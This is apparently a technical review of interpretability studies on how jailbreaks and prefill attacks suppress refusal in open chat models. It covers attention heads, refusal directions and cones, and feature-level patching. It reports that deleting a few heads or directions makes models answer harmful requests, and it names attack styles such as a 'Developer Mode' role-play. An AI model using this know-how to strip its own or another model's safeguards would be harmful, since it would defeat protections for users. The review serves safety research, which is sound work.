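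In *Robust Harmful Features Under Jailbreak Attacks*, Yin, Han and Li (2026) looked for attention heads that respond differently to a refused request and its jailbroken version. From about 10,000 attack prompts, they obtained 378 usable pairs for Llama-2-7B-Chat and 176 for Llama-3-8B-Instruct. They measured how much each head's output contributed to the refusal direction at the end of the instruction.

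About 20 heads in each model contributed less under attack, and more than 60% of these were in layers 0 to 3. A similar number contributed more under attack, mostly in layers 5 to 12. The harmful request affected both groups in much the same way, and the difference between them came from the attack text. A successful jailbreak can therefore leave some of the model's internal signs of harm intact.

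To test whether the suppressed heads mattered, Yin and colleagues gave the models ordinary harmful requests and subtracted a refusal-related vector from the heads' outputs. Changing eight heads raised the share of harmful answers from about zero to 95.0% in Llama-3 and 81.6% in Llama-2, while changing about 20 random heads produced only 4.0% and 10.2%. This is good evidence that disrupting the early heads can stop the model refusing, but weaker evidence about real attacks, because the intervention used no donor run and did not try to restore refusal in an attacked run. Yin and colleagues note that real attacks may also work in other ways.

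Deng, Yang and colleagues (2026) studied a variant of the prefill attack in *The Struggle Between Continuation and Refusal*. The attack takes a phrase that invites the model to continue and moves it from inside the user's turn to after that turn. The refused and attacked prompts therefore contain the same words, which makes them unusually well matched. Using path patching on 100 samples, the researchers found the largest effects in layers 15 to 17 and 25 to 27 of Llama-2-7B-Chat.

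There is a problem with their description of this step. They say that they copied a head's output from the attacked run into the clean run, then calculated

$$D_{\text{KL}}(P_{\text{clean}} \,\|\, P_{\text{attacked}}) - D_{\text{KL}}(P_{\text{clean}} \,\|\, P_{\text{patched}})$$

and they interpret a high score as a sign that the head matters. But if a head has no effect, the patched run is identical to the clean run. The second term is then zero, and the head gets the highest possible score. Their interpretation would make sense if they had copied clean outputs into the attacked run, so either the description or the ranking is wrong.

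In follow-up tests that do not depend on this formula, they set the outputs of highly ranked heads to zero and measured how often the attack succeeded. They called heads safety heads if removing them made the attack succeed more often, and continuation heads if removing them made it succeed less often. The table shows the attack success rate on three sets of harmful requests after they removed three heads of each type from Llama-2-7B-Chat.

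| Test set | No heads removed | Three safety heads | Three continuation heads | Three random heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvBench (520 requests) | 16.0% | 34.0% | 11.2% | 15.6% |
| JailbreakBench (100) | 26.0% | 38.0% | 20.0% | 25.0% |
| MaliciousInstruct (100) | 58.0% | 75.0% | 44.0% | 58.0% |

The heads clearly affect the outcome, but other components must also contribute, because the attack still succeeds fairly often without the three continuation heads and still fails on most AdvBench requests without the three safety heads. Deng and colleagues generated only 32 tokens per answer, so the test would miss a model that switched between refusing and complying later.

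Deng and colleagues also conclude that the safety heads mainly help Llama-2-7B-Chat to recognise harm, but mainly help Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to produce the refusal. When they removed Llama's safety heads and asked the model whether requests were harmful, the share of harmful requests it recognised fell from 89.0% to 51.5%. Removing Qwen's safety heads left the share at 97.1%.

In *JailbreakScope*, presented at USENIX Security 2026, He, Wang and colleagues studied seven attack methods on five Llama and Vicuna models. They used direct logit attribution rather than patching. This method calculates how much a component's output directly raises or lowers the logit of a chosen word. In Llama-2-7B, head 14 in layer 21 contributed most to refusal words, and head 4 in layer 26 contributed most to words of agreement.

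They conclude that all seven attacks suppress the refusal head and strengthen the agreement head, but their results for Llama-2-7B are more varied. The next table scales each head's activity so that 1 is its average on the prompts that normally activate it (refused harmful requests for the refusal head, harmless requests for the agreement head).

| Attack | Refusal head | Agreement head |
|---|---|---|
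| Optimised suffix | 0.9997 | 0.98 |
| Prompt rewritten by another model | 0.9997 | 0.98 |
| Nested fiction | 0.10 | 1.00 |
| Automatically varied role-play | 0.28 | 0.07 |

The first two attacks activated the agreement head and left the refusal head almost unchanged. Nested fiction affected both heads, while the varied role-play mostly suppressed the refusal head. So even in one model, restoring the refusal head to its normal state would probably not undo every attack, because the first two barely changed it.

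Some of the successful attacks made the model refuse at first and then comply. In one example, He et al. found that the refusal head was active for the first few words, and then its activity fell. A measurement taken just before the answer begins would miss this change.

### Why the studies point to different layers

Four of the five experiments included Llama-2-7B-Chat, yet they found the main effects at quite different depths.

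| Study | Runs compared | Method | Main location |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early Llama-2 experiment | Harmful and harmless | Patching into the harmless run | Six heads in layers 5–10 |
| Yin and colleagues | Refused and attacked | Contribution to the refusal direction, then subtraction | Suppressed heads mostly in layers 0–3 |
| Deng and colleagues | Refused and attacked | Path patching, then removal of heads | Layers 15–17 and 25–27 |
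| He and colleagues | Harmful, harmless and attacked | Direct effect on output words | Heads in layers 21 and 26 |
| Ben-Tov and colleagues | Failed and successful suffixes (Gemma-2-2B) | Patching and blocking attention | Template tokens, all layers together |

Much of the disagreement probably comes from the methods. Direct logit attribution is biased towards late heads because it leaves out effects that pass through other components. An early head that switches off a refusal head in layer 21 could score near zero. Yin and colleagues searched only up to the layer from which they took the refusal direction (layer 14 in Llama-2), so they could not have found the heads in layers 21 or 26.

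Which heads a study finds also depends on its prompts. The early experiment involved no jailbreak, so it could not find heads that respond to attack text. Deng and colleagues studied one attack, and Yin and colleagues pooled several. The attacks in *JailbreakScope* affected the same two heads so differently that an average over several methods may not describe any of them well.

The studies may have found different stages of the same process. Early heads might respond to the attack text, middle heads carry information about harm, and late heads turn the result into words of refusal or agreement. The evidence fits this account but does not establish it. A direct test would restore the early heads in attacked runs and use path patching to see whether the late heads recover. If the late heads did not recover, the two groups would probably belong to separate mechanisms.

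The six heads from the early experiment were in layers 5 to 10, and Yin and colleagues found heads in layers 5 to 12 that become more active under attack. If some heads are in both groups, heads that can trigger refusal stay active during a successful jailbreak, and the attack must overcome them elsewhere. Comparing the two lists of heads on the same prompts would show whether they overlap.

The studies agree more about positions. The early experiment found a signal at a template token, and Ben-Tov and colleagues showed that template tokens were critical for suffix attacks. The head measurements by Yin and colleagues add little support here because they cover only the end of the prompt. The studies also broadly agree that a few heads have much larger effects than the rest, although this depends on how a study ranks them.

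Locations may carry over between closely related models. He et al. found the same two leading heads in Llama-2-7B and Vicuna-7B, a fine-tuned Llama-2 model. But a shared base model doesn't guarantee this, because Nguyen et al. found differences between training methods.

### Why a ranked list of heads can mislead

A sweep often produces a list of heads ranked by effect. A head's measured effect depends on what the other heads do, so the heads at the top of the list are not necessarily the refusal mechanism.

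Backup heads are one example of self-repair, in which later components compensate for a change to an earlier one. Suppose head A adds 3 points to the refusal signal and head B, in a later layer, adds nothing. When the researcher removes A, B adds 2 points. The signal falls by only 1, so A's measured effect is only a third of its normal contribution. The researcher may miss B entirely, since removing B alone has no effect.

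This differs from ordinary redundancy, where B contributes all along and continues when A is removed. To tell the two apart, a researcher can record B's output before and after removing A. If B's output changes, the researcher can remove A again while holding B at its original output. In the example, the signal would then fall by the full 3 points.

A component's direct effect can be much larger than its total effect when later components act against it. Kramár and colleagues found direct effects about 5 and 12 times the total for two of the MLP neurons that attribution patching had most underestimated. Self-repair might also explain why intervening on six heads in the early Llama-2 experiment did not suppress refusal. But other heads that were active all along would produce the same result, and the experiment does not distinguish between the two explanations.

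Compensation can also affect restoration. If component B has become active in the attacked run because component A is inactive, restoring A may make B inactive again. Refusal might then fail to return even though A is working normally.

Even without self-repair, the effects of single heads do not generally add up. For two heads,

$$\text{effect}(A, B) = \text{effect}(A) + \text{effect}(B) + \text{interaction}$$

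and the interaction can be positive or negative. A sweep over single heads does not measure it. As Zhang and colleagues note, even very accurate estimates of single effects do not guarantee that a set of heads will behave as expected when patched together.

As Yin and colleagues changed more of the suppressed heads in Llama-3, the share of harmful answers followed an S-shaped curve. It reached 95.0% with eight heads, and the remaining 13 added only 4.5 points. The same head would look important if added near the middle of the curve but would seem to do almost nothing if added at the end. This is partly because each answer is scored only as harmful or not, which hides partial effects.

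The length of the list is also partly arbitrary. The early experiment kept heads with a score above 0.005, Deng and colleagues examined the top ten, and He and colleagues cut the list at the largest gap between neighbouring scores. Cutting at the largest gap can exclude heads that matter as a group. If one head scores 3 and forty others score 0.2 each, this rule selects only the first, although the others' scores add up to 8.

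Yin and colleagues counted a head as suppressed only if its responses to refused and attacked prompts overlapped by less than half. When they varied this limit in Llama-3, they found 7 suppressed heads at 0.4, 21 at 0.5 and 45 at 0.6. The count also depended on how much they smoothed the response distributions. Doubling the smoothing barely changed the order of the heads by overlap (rank correlation 0.978), but of all the heads counted as suppressed before or after the change, only 43% were counted both times.

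A more informative way to report a sweep is to patch the top head, then the top two, four, eight and so on, and plot how often refusal returns. The prompt pairs in this test should differ from those used to rank the heads, because some heads will rank highly by chance. If eight heads restore most refusals on new pairs, refusal is localised in a small set of heads, at least for those attacks. If it takes 300 of the 1,024, the top heads still contribute to refusal, but it is not localised in a few of them.

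## Narrowing the patch to a direction or a small subspace

Even a patch at a single site replaces thousands of numbers, many of which may be unrelated to refusal. Subspace patching copies only the part of the activation vector that lies along one or a few chosen directions.

### The subspace formula

Let *h* be the activation in the recipient run, *h′* the matching activation in the donor run, and *P* the matrix that projects a vector onto the chosen subspace. The patched activation is

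$$\tilde{h} = h - Ph + Ph'$$

Subtracting *Ph* removes the recipient's component inside the subspace, and adding *Ph′* puts the donor's component in its place. The recipient's component orthogonal to the subspace stays the same. If the subspace is the entire space, the formula reduces to whole-state patching.

In the two-dimensional example from the first section, the direction was r = (0.6, 0.8), the refused prompt gave (5, 5) and the attacked prompt gave (3.6, −0.2). Removing the attacked run's projection leaves (2.4, −1.8), and adding the clean run's projection, (4.2, 5.6), gives (6.6, 3.8). The coordinate along r is back at 7, but the remainder still comes from the attacked run. If the model now refuses, restoring that one coordinate was sufficient. If it does not, the researcher can try the opposite patch, which copies the clean run's remainder and leaves the coordinate at 2.

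For a single direction r of length 1, *P* is rrᵀ. With several directions, adding the separate projections would count any overlap twice. Kumar and Ahuja therefore use QR decomposition to convert their directions into perpendicular ones that span the same subspace.

Steering changes the same coordinate without using its value from any particular clean run. The table shows the coordinate's value after each intervention on two prompts.

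| Intervention | Prompt 1 (attacked 2, clean 7) | Prompt 2 (attacked 6, clean 8) |
|---|---|---|
| Subspace patching | 7 | 8 |
| Steering by +5 | 7 | 11 |
| Deleting the direction | 0 | 0 |

Steering by +5 suits the first prompt but overshoots on the second. Kumar and Ahuja prefer patching because a steering vector that is too small may do nothing, and one that is too large may produce nonsense. A patch takes its size from a real run, but it can still combine a coordinate from the clean run with a remainder from the attacked run that would never occur together in normal use.

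### Ways to choose the subspace

The simplest choice of direction is the difference between the mean activations on harmful and harmless prompts. This gives a separate direction for each layer and token position, so the researcher still has to test which one affects refusal most.

Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the directions along which a set of activations varies most, and the researcher can choose how many to keep. These directions depend on which activations are included. The forum post *Refusal in LLMs is mediated by a single direction*, a preview of Arditi and colleagues' 2024 paper, applied PCA to pooled activations from harmful and harmless prompts. The first component separated the two kinds of prompt and, after a certain layer, coincided with the difference of means.

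*On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models* (Wang, Miehling and colleagues, 2026) instead pairs the prompts and analyses the differences between their activations. The average of these differences is the difference of means, which PCA subtracts before measuring variation. Singular value decomposition, a closely related method, keeps it. Both methods rank directions by how much the data vary along them, and prompts may vary greatly along a direction unrelated to refusal.

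Gradient search selects a direction by its effects on the model's answers. In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) trained directions so that adding them caused refusal and deleting them stopped it, with a penalty for changing answers to harmless requests. Deleting a direction usually lowers a model's score on TruthfulQA, a test of truthful answering, but the penalty helped reduce this loss, which was on average 40% smaller than with the difference of means.

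A researcher can also restrict the patch to sparse autoencoder features. Many of these features have readable descriptions, which make a successful patch easier to interpret, but the direction that best explains refusal may not be among them.

The remaining method, distributed alignment search, learns the subspace from patching experiments. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) introduced the method, and *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) describes it as activation patching in a transformed coordinate system.

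1. Propose a variable that the model might compute, such as "this request should be refused", and decide how many dimensions to give it.
2. Rotate the activation space and swap that many coordinates between a donor run and a recipient run.
3. Check whether the output changes as the variable predicts. If not, adjust the rotation by gradient descent and try again.

The learned rotation determines *P* in the formula. The researcher has to try different numbers of dimensions by hand, but a later variant in *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) also learns this number.

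In one of the original experiments, the method found a subspace that perfectly matched a variable for whether one word entails another, but the subspace could be broken down into parts that encoded the identities of the words. A subspace that controls refusal might similarly consist of parts that encode topics or phrases. Methods that train on the effect of an intervention can also find a subspace that has more influence during the intervention than when the model runs normally.

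### One direction in 13 models

According to their forum post, Arditi and colleagues first used activation patching, path patching and attribution patching to search for a "refusal circuit" of heads and neurons. They found its rough outlines but learned little from them. They suggest this may be because fine-tuning seems to adjust existing circuits or nudge activations towards certain subspaces instead of building new circuits.

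They then tried a different hypothesis, that many kinds of harmful prompt produce one intermediate feature and that the model refuses whenever this feature is present. If refusal depends on such a bottleneck, deleting the feature should stop refusal, which tests whether the feature is necessary, and adding it should cause refusal, which tests whether it is sufficient.

Both predictions held in 13 open chat models with between 1.8 and 72 billion parameters. To test the first, Arditi and colleagues deleted the direction at every layer and token while the models answered 100 harmful requests. To test the second, they added it at one layer, across all tokens, on 128 harmless requests. They added it at its average strength on harmful prompts, so the result did not depend on an unnaturally large change. In the forum post's experiments, they had selected the direction only for its ability to stop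 refusal, which makes its ability to cause refusal a more independent test.

Because the deletion covered the whole network, it provides little evidence about any particular site. Arditi and colleagues make no claim about what the direction represents. It could be "harm", "danger", or something people have no word for. They were unsure whether the finding would hold for larger models or models trained differently.

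### How many dimensions does refusal have?

Several later papers dispute the claim that a single direction controls refusal, but they do not all measure the same thing. Wollschläger and colleagues asked how many directions can each control refusal. They searched for refusal cones, which are sets of directions formed by adding non-negative multiples of a few basis directions. To test a cone, they sampled 256 directions from it and deleted each separately.

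They found cones of up to five dimensions in all the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 models they tested. As the number of dimensions grew, more of the directions sampled from a cone failed to stop refusal, and this happened at lower dimensions in smaller Qwen models than in larger ones.

A five-dimensional cone may involve fewer than five separate mechanisms. Wollschläger and colleagues found that deleting either the difference-of-means direction or a second refusal direction at right angles to it weakened the other in later layers, so the two may influence the same process. They therefore searched for directions where deleting one leaves the strength of the other unchanged at every layer.

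The researchers found several such directions in each model. Each stopped refusal more often than a random direction did, but each new direction succeeded less often than the one before. In Gemma-2-2B, deleting several together worked better than deleting one, and deleting four or more worked better than deleting the difference-of-means direction. This is the best evidence that refusal has more than one mechanism. Its weakness is that every search used the same target answers, which the researchers had produced with the difference-of-means direction.

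They also showed that a prompt can affect one of the additional directions. Suffixes trained to suppress that direction succeeded on 36% of harmful requests, about as often as deleting it did. But the training also rewarded a compliant opening to the response, so suppressing the direction may explain only part of the suffixes' success.

Besides harmful requests, models also decline requests that are incomplete, that need abilities they lack, or that treat them as human. Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, computed a direction for each of 11 categories of refusal in three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The cosine similarity between directions was typically between 0.4 and 0.6, where 1 means that two vectors point the same way and 0 means that they are at right angles.

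Those values are compatible with a large shared component. If 11 directions all have a similarity of 0.5 with one another, their average has a similarity of 0.74 with each of them. The deletion results are also consistent with a shared component. Deleting the direction for a single category reversed at most 14% of the refusals in Gemma, 39% in Llama and 74% in Qwen. Deleting one direction computed from a mixture of all 11 categories reversed 81%, 70% and 87%, respectively. The paper's most effective deletion therefore used a single direction, although its title refers to more than one.

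Joad and colleagues also report that deleting a safety direction removed most safety refusals but left 30% to 50% of refusals in the non-safety categories. This is hard to reconcile with the pooled test, in which the direction for their core safety category reversed only 1.8% of Gemma's refusals.

When Joad and colleagues added the directions instead, all 11 had about the same effect on how often the models refused, and differed mainly in how they changed the wording. For example, a direction from incomplete requests made the model express confusion, while one from safety refusals made it talk about harm. In the main comparison, the steering was so strong that Gemma refused at least 92% of the prompts it should refuse and 93% of the harmless ones, so the refusal rates could not differ much between directions. They report the same trade-off at lower strengths.

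Wang and colleagues call a behaviour *t*-dimensional if control improves as the subspace grows to *t* dimensions and then levels off. They compared refusals of harmful requests with refusals when the prompt told the model to decline everything. In Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.1-8B, a single direction was enough to control refusal of harmful requests, and several different directions worked about equally well. When the model was told to refuse, even five dimensions did not give reliable control.

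This experiment's limits matter more for the second finding. Each test set had only 50 prompts. Wang and colleagues counted an intervention as successful only if the answer was coherent. Deleting three or more dimensions began to damage Qwen's answers, so they could not tell whether a larger subspace would have captured more of the behaviour in that model.

The clearest evidence that refusal of harmful requests isn't controlled by a single direction comes from larger reasoning models, in Winninger's *Fast Multi-dimensional Refusal Subspaces via RFM-AGOP* (2026). Winninger trained a nonlinear classifier to separate harmful prompts from harmless ones, then took the directions along which its prediction changed fastest. The table shows the percentage of harmful requests that led to a harmful answer after Winninger deleted one or more directions.

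| Model | Difference of means | One classifier direction | Three | Five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 65 | 77 | 75 | 96 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 80 | 73 | 72 | 94 |
| Qwen3-4B | 51 | 52 | 83 | 92 |
| Qwen3-8B | 7 | 20 | 62 | 73 |
| Qwen3-14B | 6 | 6 | 17 | 19 |

Deleting a single direction had little effect on refusals in the two largest models, whichever method was used to find it. General disruption does not explain the effect of deleting three or five directions, because deleting up to ten random directions left these models' refusal rates unchanged. In the 14-billion-parameter model, deleting even five directions removed only a fifth of the refusals.

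Size alone cannot explain the difference, since Arditi and colleagues had succeeded with one direction in a 72-billion-parameter model. The Qwen3 models also write out long reasoning before they answer. Winninger took the directions from the last token of the prompt, so they may miss a decision the model makes while reasoning.

*What Drives Representation Steering?* (Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha, 2026) supports this explanation. It reports that Qwen3-8B, with reasoning switched off, failed to refuse 83% of harmful requests after a single difference-of-means vector was subtracted. The comparison with Winninger's 7% is not exact, because Winninger deleted the direction instead of subtracting a vector, used other prompts and counted only answers with harmful content. Running the same prompts with reasoning on and off would settle the question.

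Winninger's additional directions were also not sufficient to cause refusal. In Qwen3-8B, adding the first direction caused refusal, but the second soon produced nonsense and the third to fifth had almost no effect. The additional directions may support refusal without being able to trigger it, although Winninger does not rule out an implementation error.

Winninger and Wollschläger et al. both describe refusal as multi-dimensional but found nearly opposite patterns. In a refusal cone, deleting any one of many directions can stop refusal, as if refusal depended on all of them. In the larger Qwen3 models, refusal persists until several directions are deleted, which suggests redundancy. Only the first pattern is compatible with one-dimensional control.

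*Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (2026) counted the principal components needed to account for 80% of the variation in activations, and found substantially more for mistaken refusals of harmless requests than for refusals of harmful ones. This count measures how varied the activations are, so it does not show how many directions a researcher must change to alter the behaviour.

One direction gives good control over refusals of harmful requests in most of the open models researchers have tested, though the larger Qwen3 models are an important exception. Usually, more than one direction works. Other kinds of refusal share part of this structure and seem to need additional dimensions.

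### Why different directions can have the same effect

Cheng and colleagues investigated what a steering vector does once it is added to a model. They compared runs with and without steering on the same prompt, and used a form of attribution patching to rank the connections between components. They scored every answer token at which the two runs disagreed, whereas most patching studies score only the first.

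About 10% of the connections after the steering layer were enough to recover 85% of the effect. The researchers then compared vectors from three methods, the difference of means and two kinds of training, in Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-3B. The vectors had similarities of only 0.10 to 0.42, but the sets of connections they acted through overlapped by about 90%. A set found with one vector also worked for the others. Dissimilar directions can therefore act through the same later components, so the number of directions is a poor estimate of the number of mechanisms.

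The vectors acted mainly on the content that attention heads passed along, and much less on which tokens the heads attended to. Holding all attention weights at their unsteered values reduced the effect by 8.8% on average, while holding the content fixed reduced it by 64%. Jailbreaks may work differently, because steering adds the vector at every token, whereas attack text can influence the template tokens only if attention heads read from it.

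Cheng and colleagues could also set 85% to 96% of a vector's entries to zero and keep most of its effect. The resulting vector is still a single direction, but it uses only a small share of the activation's dimensions.

### LOCA, a search for the changes that undo one jailbreak

The studies of dimension look for directions that work across many prompts. Kumar and Ahuja instead explain one jailbreak at a time, using LOCA (short for "local, causal"). This method makes a series of subspace patches, each at one token and along the direction of one sparse autoencoder feature.

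The method works on one layer at a time, after matching the tokens of the two prompts as described earlier.

1. Run the bare request and the jailbreak, and store the activations at the chosen layer.
2. For every token in the jailbreak and every feature, estimate how much a patch would reduce the KL divergence between the clean and attacked predictions for the first token.
3. Apply the patch with the largest predicted reduction.
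4. Let the model carry on computing from the patched activations, then calculate all the estimates again.
5. Repeat until the model refuses or the number of patches reaches a limit, which Kumar and Ahuja set at 20.

The estimate for token *i* and feature direction *v* is

$$d(i, v) = \left[\nabla_{h_i} D_{\text{KL}}(P_{\text{clean}} \,\|\, P_{\text{attacked}})^{\top} v\right]\left[(h'_i - h_i)^{\top} v\right]$$

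The first bracket is the rate at which the divergence changes as the activation moves along *v*. The second is how far the patch would move it.

This is attribution patching applied to a single direction, so the estimates can be wrong for the same reasons. Kumar and Ahuja compared predicted and actual changes for 28,000 patches in Llama and found a correlation of 0.81. The largest errors were at layer 3, the earliest layer they tested.

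Recalculating the estimates after each patch accounts for interactions between patches. In tests on Gemma-2-2B, the method performed worse when Kumar and Ahuja chose all the patches at the start, and also when they averaged the gradient over tokens.

They tested four models. The number of patches in the table is the average at the layers where refusal generally returned.

| Model | Suitable prompt pairs | Where refusal generally returned | Average number of patches |
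|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 225 | Early layers, and in all cases at layer 7 | 6–8 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 334 | Around layer 10 | 12 |
| Qwen3-8B | 222 | Around layer 22 | 10 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 438 (140 tested) | Layer 36 onwards | 9 |

The often-quoted figure of six patches therefore applies to Llama. Differences between the models may partly reflect the data used to train their sparse autoencoders. For Llama, this data included chats, with examples of misaligned behaviour, while for Gemma it consisted of web pages, code and scientific articles. If an autoencoder has no feature close to the relevant direction, the search must combine several others to approximate it.

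The number of patches needed to restore refusal tended to fall at later layers. Some of this fall is predictable, because by then the model has already gathered most of the information for its first word at the last few tokens, and fewer layers remain in which the attack can act. Consistent with this, LOCA mostly patched tokens in the user's text in Llama's early layers, and increasingly patched template tokens and punctuation in the middle layers. If refusal did not return within the limit, Kumar and Ahuja recorded the number of patches as 20, so the averages at layers with many failures are too low.

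The LOCA paper compares its method with adapted versions of two earlier methods for finding features that affect refusal, one by Lee and colleagues and one by Yeo and colleagues. Both usually failed to restore refusal within 20 patches. These methods were designed for steering, and they average over tokens and choose all their features in one step. The comparison therefore shows that LOCA is better at finding a short list of patches, but it doesn't show that the earlier methods fail at steering.

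Kumar and Ahuja counted refusal as restored when the first token matched that of the clean run. They also used a judge to check whole answers on 50 Llama examples, with all 20 patches applied. LOCA again prevented more harmful answers than the other methods. But this does not confirm that the first six or so patches were enough for a full refusal, since they only judged answers produced with all 20.

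In one example, a role-play jailbreak claimed that the model had a privileged "Developer Mode", and Llama answered a request about acquiring firearms illegally. LOCA restored the refusal with two patches at layer 11.

- At the template token for "assistant", it increased a feature that usually responds to harmful requests. The KL divergence fell to 0.77.
- At a punctuation mark in the user's text, it reduced a feature that usually responds to requests for computer code. The divergence fell to 0.04, and the model's first token matched the refusal.

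Kumar and Ahuja conclude that the attack suppressed a signal of harm and made the request resemble a harmless programming question. The patches support the claim that these two changes together were sufficient to reverse the first token. The rest of their conclusion depends on the descriptions of the features.

The same jailbreak was harder to interpret at layer 3, where LOCA needed five patches. One patched feature responded to generic text, one to newsletters and website cookies, one to chemical companies (patched at two tokens) and one to harmless chat questions. The last patch completed the refusal by *increasing* the feature for harmless questions. Kumar and Ahuja think they probably misunderstood that feature.

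The two layers give different explanations of the same jailbreak, and both sets of patches work. LOCA finds a sufficient set, but there may be others. It also isn't guaranteed to find the smallest set, because it picks the patch that looks best at each step and might miss two patches that do little separately but a lot together.

### Small sets of features and large collections of them

Two other searches looked for the features a model needs in order to refuse. They changed features while the model processed harmful requests without a jailbreak, and checked whether it answered.

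In *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, Yeo, Prakash and colleagues (2025) first selected the ten features in each layer that were most closely aligned with the refusal direction. They then used attribution patching to choose 20 of these features for each prompt, reversed their activity, and had a judge assess the answers. Combining the two steps worked better than using either alone. Without the first step, attribution patching often selected irrelevant features because it was based only on the first token.

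Yeo and colleagues repeated the search for seven categories of harm. Seven features in Gemma-2-2B and ten in Llama-3.1-8B appeared in every category. Changing these shared features stopped refusal more effectively than changing the features specific to a category, even on requests from that category. They also found that suppressing features related to harm weakened the refusal features downstream. This suggests that the model first detects harm and then uses the result to determine whether to refuse.

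The common features are the best evidence in these searches for a small shared subspace. But the method was limited to features near the refusal direction. This restriction favours overlap between categories and excludes any feature that contributes to refusal but points in a different direction.

In *Beyond I'm Sorry, I Can't*, Prakash, Yeo and colleagues (2026) studied the same two models and tried to make the set of features for each prompt as small as possible. They started with features near the refusal direction and discarded those that barely affected the probability that the first token was "I". Across 861 harmful prompts, the remaining sets together contained 110 different features in Llama and 2,538 in Gemma. Deleting a prompt's set led to a harmful answer in 70% of cases in Llama and 33% in Gemma. Deleting the same number of random active features almost never did.

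Many of the selected features were inactive on the prompts for which the search had chosen them. When Prakash and colleagues deleted only the active ones, the number of successful cases fell to 372 in Llama and 103 in Gemma. They attribute the drop to dormant features that switch on when the active ones are deleted and can take over their role. The same kind of compensation can hide the importance of an attention head. It also means that the features active during normal refusal may be too few to control it.

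The totals depend on the autoencoder as well as the model, and a different autoencoder could also produce a different list of features. Prakash and colleagues cite a study in which two autoencoders trained on the same data from different random starting points shared only about 30% of their features.

These results show why needing only a few patches per prompt does not imply that one small subspace works for all prompts. With a dictionary of 125,000 features and a 100-token prompt, LOCA has 12.5 million possible patches to choose from at each step. Suppose it uses six patches on each of 225 prompts. If it chooses the same six features every time, all the changes lie in a subspace of at most six dimensions. If it never uses a feature twice, the patches involve 1,350 feature directions, which could span hundreds of dimensions or more.

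The number of different features also doesn't show whether jailbreaks share a small subspace, because many features can point in similar directions. A researcher could test this better by running LOCA on one set of jailbreaks, combining the chosen directions into a subspace of one, five or twenty dimensions, and patching new jailbreaks only within that subspace. If five dimensions restored refusal on most of the new prompts, they would form a small shared subspace for those attacks at that layer. If refusal returned only when LOCA could select new features for each prompt, the vulnerability would not be confined to a small subspace, even though each prompt's explanation used only a few features.

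## Controls that separate a safety mechanism from mere disruption

When a patch brings refusal back, it may have restored whatever the jailbreak changed. But it may also have disrupted the model's computation so much that the model could no longer follow the jailbreak prompt, which many large changes could do. To distinguish these explanations, a researcher repeats the intervention with one element replaced and compares the results.

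Kwon's 2026 study of the prefill attack, which forces an answer to begin with a few words of agreement, has an unusually full set of such controls. Most of the experiments used Qwen2.5-1.5B and 100 harmful requests from AdvBench, and counted refusals by searching for typical refusal phrases. About a third of the controls did not support the result they tested.

### Why patching the prompt restores nothing

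As the first section explained, a prefill attack leaves the activations over the prompt unchanged, including those at the template tokens. In the formula for subspace patching, the donor activation *h′* therefore equals the recipient activation *h*, which gives

$$\tilde{h} = h - Ph + Ph' = h$$

for any subspace. Whole-state patching also replaces the vector with itself. A sweep over the prompt would therefore show zero recovery at every site, even if the model needed some of those sites in order to refuse.

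In the clean run, the model computes the first word of its refusal from the activation at the last prompt token. The same activation in the attacked run would produce the same word, but the attacker has already supplied the opening of the response. The model continues from that opening, and its later tokens can still attend to the harmful request.

The model's internal signal of harm still seems to have some influence. When Kwon tried a weaker opening, the model refused 41 of 70 harmful requests and complied with the other 29. The harm score at the last prompt token predicted which requests it refused, though only moderately well (0.63 to 0.72 depending on the layer, where 0.5 is chance).

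### A harmless donor

Kwon restored refusal by replacing the activation at the start of the attacked answer with an average activation from harmful requests, but an average from harmless requests worked just as well. Both averages came from the last prompt token. Each restored refusal in 97% of cases at layer 8 and in all cases at layers 10, 12 and 14.

The harmless-donor control shows that the restoration did not depend on anything specific to harmful requests. Without this control, the result would suggest that the attack had removed a signal of harm and the patch had put it back.

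Kwon calls the effect generic disruption. A more specific explanation is also possible. Both averages come from the point where the model is about to start its answer, so either one might return the model to that point, where it processes the harmful request again and refuses. *Any-Depth Alignment* found something similar by reinserting the tokens that open the assistant's turn. After a forced opening of 100 tokens, Claude Sonnet 4 refused fewer than 25% of harmful requests. With the reinserted tokens, it refused over 95%, even when the forced opening was 500 tokens long.

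Patching the same averages into attacked runs on harmless requests would help distinguish between the explanations. If the model refused those requests too, the patch would simply be triggering refusals. If the model answered them, the patch would probably be restoring its processing of the request.

### Random directions of the same size

Kwon then tried a narrower intervention, adding a vector along the harm direction at every position in the answer. The harm direction came from a probe that separates harmful from harmless requests. The paper calls this subspace patching, but it is steering in the sense used here. With the vector added at layer 12, the model refused 48% of the attacked requests, compared with at most 7% without it.

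The added vector was as long as a typical activation at that layer. A change this large might disrupt the attack whatever its direction, and could put the model into states it would never reach by itself. As a control, Kwon added 24 random vectors of the same length, all at right angles to the harm direction. On average they restored 14% of refusals, 34 percentage points fewer than the harm direction did (95% confidence interval 22 to 46). Nearly a third of the harm direction's effect could therefore have come from the size of the change alone.

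The individual random vectors restored between 0% and 60% of refusals, so using only one as a control could have made the harm direction look either very effective or useless.

The variation among the random vectors also weakens the result at layer 8, where the harm direction restored 33% and the random vectors averaged 16%. The confidence interval again excludes zero, but it only compares the harm direction with the average. Four of the random vectors, about one in six, restored more than the harm direction, so the result is weak evidence that the direction is special at that layer.

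### Position, strength and injection site

The next control varied the vector's strength and its position in the answer. It covered 22 positions, which were the forced opening plus 18 generated tokens. The total in the table is the strength multiplied by the number of positions.

| Positions changed | Strength at each | Total | Refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 22 | 1 | 22 | 41% |
| First half | 1 | 11 | 42% |
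| First half | 2 | 22 | 47% |
| Second half | 2 | 22 | 6% |
| All 22 | 0.5 | 11 | 0% |
| Every other position | 1 | 11 | 1% |
| Every other position | 2 | 22 | 48% |

Changing the first half of the answer worked as well as changing all of it. The total amount added cannot explain this, because a total of 11 restored 42% of refusals when added to the first half but none when spread over the whole answer. Each position also seems to have a threshold, since halving the strength everywhere removed the effect.

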